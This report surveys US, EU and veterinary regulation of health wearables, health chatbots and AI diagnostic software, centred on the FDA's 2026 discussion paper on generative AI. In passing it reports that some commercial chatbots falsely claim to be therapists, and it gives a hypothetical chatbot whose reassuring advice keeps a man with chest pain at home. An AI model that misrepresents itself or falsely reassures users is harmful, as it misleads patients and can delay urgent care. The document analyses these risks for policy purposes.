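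*Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* cites a review of 23 validation studies in which mean differences in systolic blood pressure ranged from 0.3 to 7.8 mmHg. A small mean difference can hide large errors, because a device that reads 15 mmHg too high for one person and 15 mmHg too low for another has an average error of zero. As of 2026, no consumer cuffless device had completed full validation across groups such as pregnant women, elderly people and patients with an irregular heartbeat. WHOOP tested its blood pressure feature internally but acknowledges in *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery* that the feature had no independent validation.

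The American Heart Association's *CHTI Newsletter 1225* (2026) reports that cuffless blood pressure monitors are not yet accurate enough to diagnose hypertension or guide its treatment. Caiani (2026), in *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices*, also advises against using them in clinical decisions.

### The case for and against the policy

Hypertension is common and usually has no symptoms, so many people do not know they have it. A watch can take readings far more often than a doctor. *Wearable devices in the management of hypertension* argues that wearables could make large-scale screening possible and detect hypertension that appears only at night or outside the clinic. Caiani adds that their lower cost could help places with few medical resources. Karow doubts that a rough estimate does much harm, because a worried user will probably seek a proper test. The new policy may also be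 fairer to small companies. Gonzalez and Newberger say the FDA used to tell cautious small companies that their products were devices while large technology companies sold similar ones without review.

The screening argument is weak because screening is a medical purpose. The FDA requires wellness companies to disclaim that purpose and forbids the clear warnings that would make screening work. The access argument is also weaker for watches that must be calibrated with a cuff, since anyone who can calibrate the watch already has a more accurate instrument. Regular calibration does help, though, by making the user take a proper reading every few weeks.

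Karow's user worries after seeing a high reading, but the FDA's concern in 2025 was about people who see a falsely normal reading and have no reason to worry. Even a product the FDA has reviewed may offer little reassurance. The agency cleared Apple's hypertension alert in September 2025. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) describes a validation study in which the alert reached 41.2% of people with undiagnosed hypertension and 7.7% of people without it. If 200 of 1,000 users had undiagnosed hypertension, about 82 of them would get an alert and 118 would not. About 14% of all users who got no alert would still have hypertension, compared with 20% of the whole group.

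Doctors can take Apple's error rates into account because they are public, but wellness companies do not have to publish theirs. Neither the FDA's warning letter nor its safety notice included a count of people harmed by wrong wearable readings, and such cases will be hard to find now that makers do not have to report them.

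## When a chatbot that answers health questions counts as a medical device

A program that recommends treatment directly to a patient can be a medical device. The law excludes some clinical decision support software from that definition, but the exclusion doesn't cover advice for patients. UpDoc, for example, needed FDA clearance before it could tell patients how much insulin to take, although it only applies a doctor's plan. Anyone can also ask ChatGPT how much insulin to take, but the FDA has not reviewed ChatGPT, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview.

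### Why companies can sell chatbots without review

The main reason a general chatbot may not count as a medical device is its intended use. Companies offer these chatbots for almost anything, from fixing code to planning a holiday, and not for a specifically medical purpose, even though the same model also answers health questions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

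This argument has limits, because what a seller knows about how customers use its product also counts towards intended use. Chatbot makers know a good deal about this. OpenAI says that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Microsoft says its Copilot products handle more than 50 million consumer health questions a day, according to Fortune (2026). But such knowledge is only one kind of evidence of intended use. If it were enough by itself, search engines would probably be medical devices too.

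Companies also say that their chatbots are not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA considers these disclaimers but can disregard them, as it did when WHOOP said its blood pressure feature was not medical. A disclaimer carries more weight when the rest of the marketing is consistent with it.

Even if some uses of a chatbot make it a device, the FDA can decline to enforce the rules, as it already does for many wellness and disease-management products. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter products in 2024. The feature analyses users' data and gives them wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need a premarket submission.

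The FDA has gone further in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. This product would be hard to defend as general-purpose software because its purpose is plainly medical, but the FDA has chosen to let it reach patients without premarket authorisation.

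### The health products of 2026

In 2026 the large AI companies launched products specifically for health, which weakened the argument that their chatbots have no particular purpose. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January, the day after the FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products and decision support. It is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that it can help people understand recent test results, prepare for appointments and get advice on diet and exercise, but that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports medical care without replacing it.

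OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians gave feedback on its models' answers, which shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Judging how urgently someone needs care is a medical task, and mistakes can be dangerous. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reported that the marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms.

OpenAI's own rules for users add to the confusion. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* reported that on 29 October 2025 the company barred people from using ChatGPT for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, though OpenAI said this was not a new restriction. Ten weeks later it launched a product whose main attraction was tailoring answers to a person's medical records. The rule and the product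 are compatible if explaining a test result is not medical advice. But a user who asks whether a high potassium result can wait until Monday is asking for medical advice by any ordinary standard.

Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March and called it a step towards "medical superintelligence", which it described as AI with a general physician's breadth and a specialist's depth. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* invites people to ask "what your symptoms might mean" and what kind of care to look for, then states that the product is "not intended to diagnose or treat medical conditions". Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* also disclaims preventing disease. In an answer about health privacy law, the company calls Copilot Health a "direct-to-consumer wellness product". That description fits advice about sleep or stretching before a run, but it fits the symptom questions poorly, because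 working out what symptoms mean is a large part of diagnosis, and the statutory wellness exclusion covers software only if it is unrelated to diagnosis.

Anthropic entered the market with Claude for Healthcare. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes that Anthropic directs users to health care professionals for personalised guidance, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers. OpenAI rules out, in its terms, relying on its product to diagnose or treat "any health condition".

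The FDA has said little to settle whether these products count as medical devices. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device, which contradicts the claim by UpDoc's maker. In the discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that companies are using generative AI for many health purposes and that some or all of these may fall outside the focus of its device oversight, but it doesn't specify which. Its 2025 argument against WHOOP would seem to cover a chatbot that explains symptoms, since explaining symptoms is at least as closely tied to diagnosis as estimating blood pressure, but the agency has largely abandoned that argument.

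### The advisory committee on mental health

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first discussed generative AI in November 2024. In its summary for that meeting, the FDA wrote that its approach to generative AI devices had much in common with its approach to other AI devices. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss mental health.

The agency asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription-only generative AI program that offers therapy to a patient with major depressive disorder who does not want traditional therapy. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the panel hesitated to recommend the program for higher-risk patients, including children and adolescents, without clinician oversight.

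This hypothetical product was easier to regulate than the chatbots people already use. The patient had a diagnosis and a prescription, and the company openly sold its software as a treatment, so the FDA could require evidence before sale. Experts at the meeting noted that a teenager who confides in a general chatbot may have no diagnosis or prescription, and may do so without any clinician knowing. MedTech Dive cites a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

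Some states have passed laws on AI therapy. The FDA plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but its parent department did not say explicitly whether the agency was working on a policy for generative AI in mental health. This guidance would help a company that accepts that its product is a device, but would do little about a chatbot whose maker says it isn't one.

### The two axes of risk

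On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change FDA policy. The paper covers only software that already counts as a medical device, but it gives the clearest account so far of how the FDA judges advice from a chatbot.

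The FDA proposes to assess each function of a product on two axes: what the software does, and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

- Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
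- Action under a health professional's supervision
- Fully autonomous action

The consequences axis runs from limited to severe. Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples, which show that information alone can carry a high risk:

| Example | What the software provides | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Information | Lower |
| Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain | Information | Higher |
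| How to adjust long-acting insulin | Information | Higher |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Action | Lower |
| Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke | Action | Higher |

Someone who wrongly puts hydrocortisone on a rash will probably just keep itching, but someone who stays at home with a heart attack may die, even though the software only supplied words and the person made the decision.

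The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA is also considering whole conversations, because a chatbot can start with general information and drift into telling the user what to do.

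Suppose a 58-year-old man asks a chatbot about heartburn after a heavy dinner, and it explains acid reflux. He adds that the discomfort has spread to his left arm. The chatbot replies that reflux still seems likely, that an antacid often helps, and that he should talk to his doctor if the pain continues. Each sentence sounds cautious, but together they give him a reason to stay at home. Under the FDA's approach, the conversation would probably count as action-directing and the possible harm would probably count as severe, even though the chatbot mentioned a doctor.

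A patient who asks a chatbot about his heart may not notice a mistake that a cardiologist would catch. The FDA is therefore considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for professionals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency links this question to the independent-review criterion for decision support. The same concern applies, less strongly, to a general practitioner who uses a tool designed for specialists. It also applies to software that takes measurements or processes signals, since users often cannot verify the result.

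The FDA counts it as a mistake when a chatbot recommends either less urgent or more urgent care than a person needs. Under-triage, which the agency calls under-escalation, can delay needed care. Sending everyone with heartburn to an emergency department also does harm, through unnecessary treatment, anxiety and crowded hospitals, and users may eventually stop believing the chatbot's warnings. A company therefore could not make its product safe by having it always recommend emergency care.

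### How the FDA might test a chatbot

The FDA's proposed "competency" assessment begins with benchmarks in ten areas, from which the agency would choose according to the product's purpose and risk. Innolitics lists tests of whether the software detects an emergency as a conversation develops, avoids false reassurance, expresses uncertainty and asks the right follow-up questions. Testers would also rephrase questions, try emotional manipulation, and compare the software's performance across dialects and literacy levels. Refusing too many legitimate questions would also count against the software.

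The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. It could run the software on past patients' questions, or use "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside a clinic but nobody acts on its answers. Trained actors could play patients, or clinicians could judge the software's answers in real cases. Only some products would need a prospective clinical study. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The choice of comparison matters because software could match an average doctor and still make serious mistakes.

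OpenAI already does something similar to the first stage. It evaluates the model behind ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, a set of tests it created with physicians, who wrote the marking criteria. But the FDA wants the people who judge the answers to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. It would also test the finished product as users encounter it, because instructions, safety filters and connected records can all change how a model answers.

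For products built on another company's model, the FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about training data, known failures and updates. Device makers could then cite this information in their own applications. The FDA admits that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Under this arrangement, a developer could help another company's device through review while its own consumer chatbot, running on the same model, was never reviewed.

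### What the paper leaves open

The largest gap is that the FDA does not explain which functions count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue that will be critically important for many developers. A company could use the two axes to conclude that its advice on chest pain is high-risk and still not know whether it needs FDA permission to offer that advice.

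Lawyers differ on how urgently companies should respond. Crowell & Moring advise companies to reconsider if they have concluded that their generative AI tools fall outside FDA jurisdiction or under enforcement discretion. They single out apps that give patients clinical information "even if framed as educational". Arnold & Porter stress that the paper does not change the policy on decision support, and that its two axes do not correspond exactly to the criteria in the statute. Arnold & Porter's reading is the safer account of current law, because the FDA says the policy has not changed, but Crowell & Moring's advice is sensible for a company planning several years ahead.

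Covington also notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence a product would need at each position on the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes I, II and III. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency does not explain how a company should write design requirements for software whose outputs vary. Without those requirements, it is unclear what a product must achieve to pass.

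The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it suggests. Lenz thinks the testing ideas fit existing procedures but those for monitoring products after sale may need new authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have concerns about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. State boards license doctors, so an FDA examination modelled on medical training could make it unclear which regulator is in charge.

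Covington expects that formal FDA policy on generative AI could take months or years. It notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with key guidance following years later. In the meantime, Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to tasks that don't trigger device rules.

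### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the position of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models. The Chamber supports using the two axes to think about risk, but wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device. It also wants the grid to guide evidence and safety measures, but not to determine a product's class or route to market.

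The Chamber accepts that "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive. It objects that the FDA has only explained what fails to reduce directiveness, and has not given companies clear criteria for judging how directive a product is. It asks for worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also warns that if a small difference in description leads to a much heavier burden, companies will design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. WHOOP's dispute with the FDA under the wellness rules supports this warning, because the company ended it partly by changing the boundaries on a dial.

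The Chamber objects to any presumption that advice to patients is riskier than advice to professionals. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is fair, because a doctor can correct the first tool's mistakes before anyone acts on them. It is less reassuring about general chatbots, which can do both in a single conversation.

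Vaidya reported that groups representing health care providers focused on developers' responsibility. That responsibility also bears on who should pay for errors. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

The most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency suggests that companies could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this trade-off, though it sells regulatory and engineering services to such companies and so has an interest in the outcome. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one population, months before launch, whereas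 monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything. Its point about versions is sound, because a developer can update a model after the FDA has reviewed a product built on it.

But monitoring finds mistakes only after people have relied on them, and it works less well for advice than for many other products. A clinician who reviewed the chatbot's conversation with the man with chest pain could see that the answer was dangerous, but a company that reviews only a sample of conversations may miss it. Unless the man writes again, the company may also never learn whether he went to hospital.

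It is also uncertain whether both sides would keep their part of the bargain. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered before to accept postmarket data in place of some premarket certainty, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. Industry, in turn, may resist monitoring devices after sale. Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA asked earlier about measuring how AI devices perform in practice, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements. According to 24x7 Magazine, the American Hospital Association took a middle position, suggesting that detailed monitoring plans from manufacturers, with extra controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance.

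This monitoring would not apply to a chatbot that is not a device. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. Companies could then no longer avoid oversight by leaving health uses out of their marketing. But the law classifies products by their intended use, so this would be a large change, and the FDA might need Congress to change the definition of a device first.

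## Why veterinary devices need no approval in the United States

Federal law treats software for reading dogs' X-rays as a medical device, because the definition covers articles for diagnosing disease in "man or other animals". The company selling it can't argue, as the seller of a general chatbot can, that its product has no particular medical purpose, since people buy it to find disease. But the company can start selling it without showing the FDA how well it works, because Congress wrote most of the device rules for human devices only.

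### The wording of the statute

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device in one section and sets out device makers' duties in others. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the FDA sorts only human devices into classes I, II and III, and judges their safety for the "persons" meant to use them. PMA and De Novo depend on this classification, so neither applies to a device for dogs. The same limit applies to the 510(k) requirement, in the U.S. Code's *Registration of producers of drugs or devices*, and to the general duty to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions, in the section after the U.S. Code's *Program to improve the device recall system*.

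| Rule | Wording in the statute | Applies to animal-only devices? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a device | "man or other animals" | Yes |
| Classes I to III | "classes of devices intended for human use" | No |
| 510(k) | "a device intended for human use" | No |
| Incident reports | "a device intended for human use" | No |
| Registration | "a device or devices" | Yes, but the FDA exempts the makers |

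Registration is different because the statute requires it of every device maker and does not mention human use. But the statute also lets the FDA exempt groups of makers if it finds their registration unnecessary to protect public health. The eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*, a regulation dating from 1977, exempts manufacturers of "devices to be used solely for veterinary purposes".

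Companies exempt from registration also do not have to give the FDA a list of their devices, and the agency's inspection schedule does not cover them. The FDA therefore has no veterinary equivalent of its public list of AI-enabled devices for people, and nobody can look up how many AI tools for animals are on sale.

The FDA could remove the registration exemption by changing its own regulation, but only Congress could introduce a veterinary 510(k). The current 510(k) requirement applies to registered companies only when they sell a device "intended for human use".

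It is less clear whether companies that make only animal devices must report repairs or withdrawals made to reduce a health risk. The statute directs the FDA to require these reports for "a device" and does not mention human use, but the FDA describes such companies as exempt from reporting after sale.

### Compliance policy guide 655.100

The FDA's written policy, *CPG Sec. 655.100 Devices for Use in Animals* (1980), is only a few sentences long. It notes that many animal devices have the same purpose and function as human ones, while others have no human counterpart. Under the policy, animal devices need no clearance before sale, but the agency's Center for Veterinary Medicine may find them adulterated or misbranded. FDA staff who suspect that a device is hazardous can refer it to the Center and recommend action.

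The FDA last revised the guide in June 1987. It still appears in the agency's *Chapter 6*, a list of veterinary policies, although the FDA withdrew several neighbouring guides in 2020. The guide describes the lack of premarket review but did not create it, so the FDA could not introduce review by rewriting the guide.

The bans on adulteration and misbranding leave the manufacturer responsible for making its device safe, effective and properly labelled, with directions for each species. The FDA's *CPG Sec. 607.100* explains that a device may work differently in different species, and within a species depending on sex, age, weight or size. Requiring directions for each species is sensible for AI, since a model trained mostly on large dogs may do badly on cats. But the FDA does not check the directions before sale, and it warns vets that labels on animal devices may be less well developed than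 those on approved animal drugs.

Two other sets of rules apply to some products. A veterinary MRI scanner or X-ray machine must meet the federal rules for electronic products that emit radiation, but those rules don't cover software that only reads the images, because it emits no radiation. Food law applies when the animal or its products will be eaten. The FDA generally lets vets use devices as they see fit, but it is illegal to use one on a cow in a way that makes the meat or milk unsafe under that law.

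Vets are also free to use human devices on animals. The AAVSB's *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025), a white paper from the association of boards that license North American vets, cautions that the FDA's review of a device for people does not cover any use on animals.

### How animal drugs differ

Unlike a veterinary device, an animal drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it, conditionally approves it or adds it to an official index. The FDA's *Animal Drugs Marketed as Animal Devices* explains that for full approval, the company must prove that the drug is safe and effective for a specific use in a specific species. The company must also show that it can make every batch to the same standard and that the label is truthful and complete. If people will eat the treated animals or their products, the company must prove that the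 food is safe too.

After approval, the company must report every problem with the drug to the FDA, including cases where it did not work. Companies pay the FDA fees to review animal drugs, but there are no such fees for animal devices.

The law distinguishes drugs from devices by how they work, not by how dangerous they are. A product that relies on a chemical action in or on the body, or that the body has to metabolise, is a drug. Insulin is therefore a drug, and a company needs the FDA's permission to sell it for diabetic cats. A company would need no permission to sell software that tells vets how much insulin to inject, although the wrong dose can kill a cat. UpDoc, which calculates insulin doses for people, had to go through the FDA's 510(k) process.

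Without FDA review of a device, the agency writes, vets, owners and farmers "have no way to know if it's safe and effective". It adds that because companies don't have to report problems, the FDA may be slow to learn that a device is causing harm. The agency makes these points to discourage companies from passing off drugs as devices, but they apply equally to genuine devices.

### What the FDA has acted against

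The FDA has used its powers against at least one type of animal device, a collar that gave dogs an electric shock when they barked. According to the FDA's *Sec. 655.300 Barking Dog Collar (CPG 7125a.02)* (1980), the agency's tests confirmed complaints of severe burns. Car horns and slamming doors also set off the shocks. The veterinary centre considered the collar a device because it was meant to affect barking, "a natural dog function", and supported regulatory action because the collar was dangerous. The FDA later withdrew this guide along with others it considered outdated.

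There appears to be no public case of the FDA acting against veterinary software. In its *Letters to Veterinary Professionals*, the FDA has warned that Megadyne grounding pads, used in electrosurgery, can burn animals. It has also told vets about a software correction for infusion pumps. But both products were human devices, so their manufacturers had to report problems.

The veterinary centre takes relatively few public enforcement actions of any kind. Snow and Koblitz (2025), in *Is FDA Man's Best Friend's Best Friend?*, counted 22 published warning letters from the centre in 2024, six of them to online retailers selling unapproved drugs for seizures in cats and dogs. Koblitz and Levy (2025), in *Every Claim You Make, Every Step You Take…CVM Will Be Watching You*, report that most of the centre's warning letters concern products that are in fact new animal drugs. The AVMA, the main American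 veterinary association, also focuses on drugs. Its *Unapproved new animal drugs marketed as devices* asks the FDA to do more about companies that sell drugs to vets as devices.

The lack of cases against software is weak evidence that it works well. Vets and owners can report a faulty device to the FDA on a voluntary form, but they are less likely to notice a missed tumour than a burn. The FDA could also test the collars directly, but to test software that reads X-rays, it would need a large set of animal X-rays with reliable diagnoses.

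### Whether the decision-support exclusion covers advice for vets

The FDA does not appear to have said whether a vet counts as a health care professional under the 2016 exclusion for clinical decision support.

It is debatable whether a vet counts as a "health care professional" under the exclusion. The exclusion is in a part of the statute that the U.S. Code titles *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, which suggests that it covers only human devices. But to explain why vets may use devices off-label, the FDA relies on another section of the same act, which protects the freedom of a "health care practitioner" to use lawfully marketed devices on patients. If a vet is a health care practitioner under that section, a company could argue that a vet is also a health care professional under the exclusion.

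Whether the exclusion applies to veterinary software would affect what the FDA could do after a product is on sale, but not premarket review, which the software does not need either way. Suppose a company sells a program that reads a vet's typed notes and lists possible diagnoses with the reasons for each. If the exclusion applies, the program is not a device, and the FDA would lose the power to treat it as an adulterated or misbranded one, even if its advice was dangerous. Software that reads X-rays would remain a device in either case, because it analyses images.

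### The veterinary centre's own work on AI

Staff of the Center for Veterinary Medicine describe its AI work in the journal article *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in veterinary medicine* (Duggirala, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). The article lists five areas: an agenda for encouraging innovation, the use of AI in regulatory processes, genetic research, new computer systems and the monitoring of drug safety. It gives the authors' views, not official FDA policy.

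Much of this work uses AI to help the FDA do its own job. In one project, the centre trained models to predict from a bacterium's genome how much of an antibiotic is needed to stop its growth. The researchers used more than 32,000 genomes from four groups of bacteria and tested the models on data left out of training. On average, 94% to 97% of the predictions were between half and double the laboratory result, depending on the group. The centre also receives more than 100,000 reports a year about problems with animal drugs, and is exploring whether AI could sort and code them.

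The article's discussion of AI made by companies is mostly about drugs. The centre helped write FDA guidance on using AI to produce evidence for drug applications, and it expects people to oversee such systems, document them and check the quality of their data. It also wants to learn how the animal health industry establishes that its models are trustworthy. But Duggirala and colleagues describe no programme for evaluating the tools that vets use to diagnose animals. A company selling an X-ray reader for dogs does not have to test it on unseen data or publish the results, as the centre did with its own bacterial models.

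### The case for leaving devices unreviewed

Companies benefit from getting products to market quickly. Venable's *The Veterinary Device Advantage* (2026), a webinar summary from a law firm that advises animal health companies, presents devices as one of the fastest ways to start selling a product for animals. The manufacturer still has to keep evidence that its product is safe and works, and the FDA usually gets involved only after a complaint, an inspection or an injury. Vets and their patients may also benefit. AAVSB expects many AI tools to help vets intervene sooner or diagnose more accurately, and thinks administrative software could reduce burnout.

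Cost is a stronger argument, because the market for an animal product can be very small. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Transforming Animal Health in the U.S. for the 21st Century* (2025) reports the findings of an independent panel that the FDA's veterinary centre helped fund. People in the industry told the panel that the review of animal drugs was slow, expensive and unpredictable, and that the burden fell hardest on small companies. Developers also neglect less common species because sales would not cover the cost of approval. *Modernizing Animal Health Regulation for a More Secure Future*, from the Animal Health Institute, an industry group, also blames the cost and length of approval for keeping many treatments off the market.

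If device review worked the same way, a company with an X-ray reader for dogs might never adapt it for rabbits. But much of the cost of drug approval comes from work that software does not need, such as proving that a factory can make consistent batches. A software company could do much of its testing on stored images. The Reagan-Udall panel also wanted Congress and the FDA to speed up drug review, not to abolish it.

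The third argument is that society accepts more risk for animals than for people. Justin Coen, a partner at Venable, described a "much greater tolerance for animal health risk", though the firm notes that this tolerance shrinks when an animal is part of the food supply. This accurately describes current law, but it better supports a lower standard than no standard, because people can only decide whether to accept a risk if they have some idea how large it is. For example, an owner deciding whether to pay for surgery after a scan might want to know how often the software is wrong.

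Finally, a vet usually decides whether to act on the software's advice. AAVSB compares unreviewed AI to extralabel drugs, which vets give to animals in ways the label does not cover, after weighing the likely benefit against the uncertainty. This comparison is too favorable to the software, which may have passed no review for any species. Federal law allows extralabel use of approved drugs, so the vet at least knows that the drug passed a review for some other use and can read a label based on that review.

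### The case for review

The main argument for review is that vets cannot easily evaluate the software themselves. AAVSB notes that veterinary AI has no standard benchmarks and no established place to collect error reports, and that users cannot see how the software reaches its results. A clinic could compare an X-ray reader with a specialist's opinion on its own cases, but collecting enough examples of a rare disease would take a long time. A regulator could require the company to do this once for all its customers. Independent testers have found frequent errors in commercial X-ray readers.

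Venit (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine*, a presentation by AAVSB's chief veterinary officer, accepts that the lack of uniform oversight allows faster innovation. But she cites an article by Bertin and colleagues for the concern that developers may use veterinary medicine as a "sandbox" for testing products. A company could sell an early version to clinics, learn from its mistakes on pets, and then take an improved product through review for human use. Animals would then bear the risk of testing that mostly benefits people.

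Venit gives no example of a company doing this. Errors on images of dogs' chests are limited evidence of how software will perform on people, so a company using this strategy would still need human data for its 510(k). The concern is more convincing for features that work similarly for animals and people, such as a program that summarises medical records or a chatbot that asks about symptoms. Even companies with no plans to move into human medicine have less reason to test thoroughly before launch, because they can sell first and test later.

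Requiring review would not solve every problem. Many AI devices for people passed FDA review with little clinical evidence, so a veterinary version of the 510(k) might establish only that a new X-ray tool resembles an old one. The first products would also need predicates, the earlier devices they are compared with, and the veterinary tools already on sale have never been reviewed.

Device review might not cover the chatbots that owners consult at home either. AAVSB considers these a potentially large risk to the public and says they are difficult to regulate without federal oversight, because state boards have little power to stop them. But if a general chatbot is not a medical device when asked about a child's health, it is unlikely to be one when asked about a dog's. To cover these chatbots, Congress would have to address intended use as well as the words "human use".

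### Possible reforms and their cost

A detailed proposal for veterinary premarket review, with an estimate of its cost, is hard to find. The Reagan-Udall panel mentions devices in only one of its recommendations on product review, which is that the FDA improve its database of problems with animal drugs and devices. Users told the panel that the database was difficult to search without knowing how to code. AAVSB wants its member boards to educate vets about existing rules, and suggests that any new rules should clarify those or address the riskiest uses of AI. It fears that rules for every use could hold back helpful tools.

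The most practical first step would be a registry. The FDA could end or narrow its 1977 exemption so that companies selling diagnostic AI for animals had to register and list their products. This would not require a new statute, and companies would not have to prove anything before sale. Vets and researchers would at least know which products exist and who makes them. But the FDA would have to explain why registration is now necessary to protect public health, which is easier for software used on dairy herds than on pet cats.

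Mandatory incident reports would be more useful, but the FDA would probably need Congress to extend the main reporting duty beyond devices for human use. The reports would also add work for a centre that already has trouble keeping up. Duggirala and colleagues write that the centre's ageing computer systems are not ready for AI, and that a lack of funding for work after approval limits the use of AI to monitor drug safety.

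Premarket review would be the most expensive option. The FDA would need reviewers who understand both software and animal medicine, and companies would need test data for each species. Since companies pay no review fees for animal devices, Congress would have to fund the work from taxes or create a new fee. Negotiations have begun on renewing the law on animal drug fees, and Congress could consider a device fee as part of that renewal. The Animal Health Institute wants to use the renewal to modernise the system and bring products to market sooner, so the industry would probably resist a new fee and a new review.

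## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada

American law treats software that reads dogs' X-rays as a medical device but does not require a review before sale. In the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom, the same software is not a medical device. Canada's main statute covers it, but the licensing rules do not. Of the four products in the earlier example, only the hospital X-ray reader clearly needs an outside review in the EU, the United Kingdom and Canada. The wellness coach and the chatbot may need one if their maker gives them a medical purpose.

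### What the EU counts as a device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), covers software and other articles "intended by the manufacturer to be used, alone or in combination, for human beings". They must also have a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. The dog X-ray reader has a medical purpose but no human patient, so the regulation does not apply to it before or after sale. Its maker does not have to report incidents, and device regulators cannot order it off the market. The FDA can at least act against an animal device that is adulterated or misbranded.

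Some companies seek a CE mark for veterinary diagnostic AI even though the law does not require one, according to the consultancy blog First AI Movers. The mark indicates that a product meets EU product laws. It may relate to use on people or to another law, such as the one on radio equipment, so it is not evidence that the software works on dogs.

The regulation's preamble excludes lifestyle and well-being software from the definition of a medical device, along with general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it. A coaching app that suggests an earlier bedtime is therefore not a medical device, but it would be if its maker sold it to treat insomnia. A general chatbot is also outside the definition as long as its maker does not give it a medical purpose.

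### The software rule

The EU sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The makers of most class I devices declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules. For higher classes, a notified body must first assess the device or the maker's quality system. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate for this work.

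Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of most software. Software is class IIa if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The rest of the rule, quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy, puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz (2026) notes that virtually no medical software is in that class.

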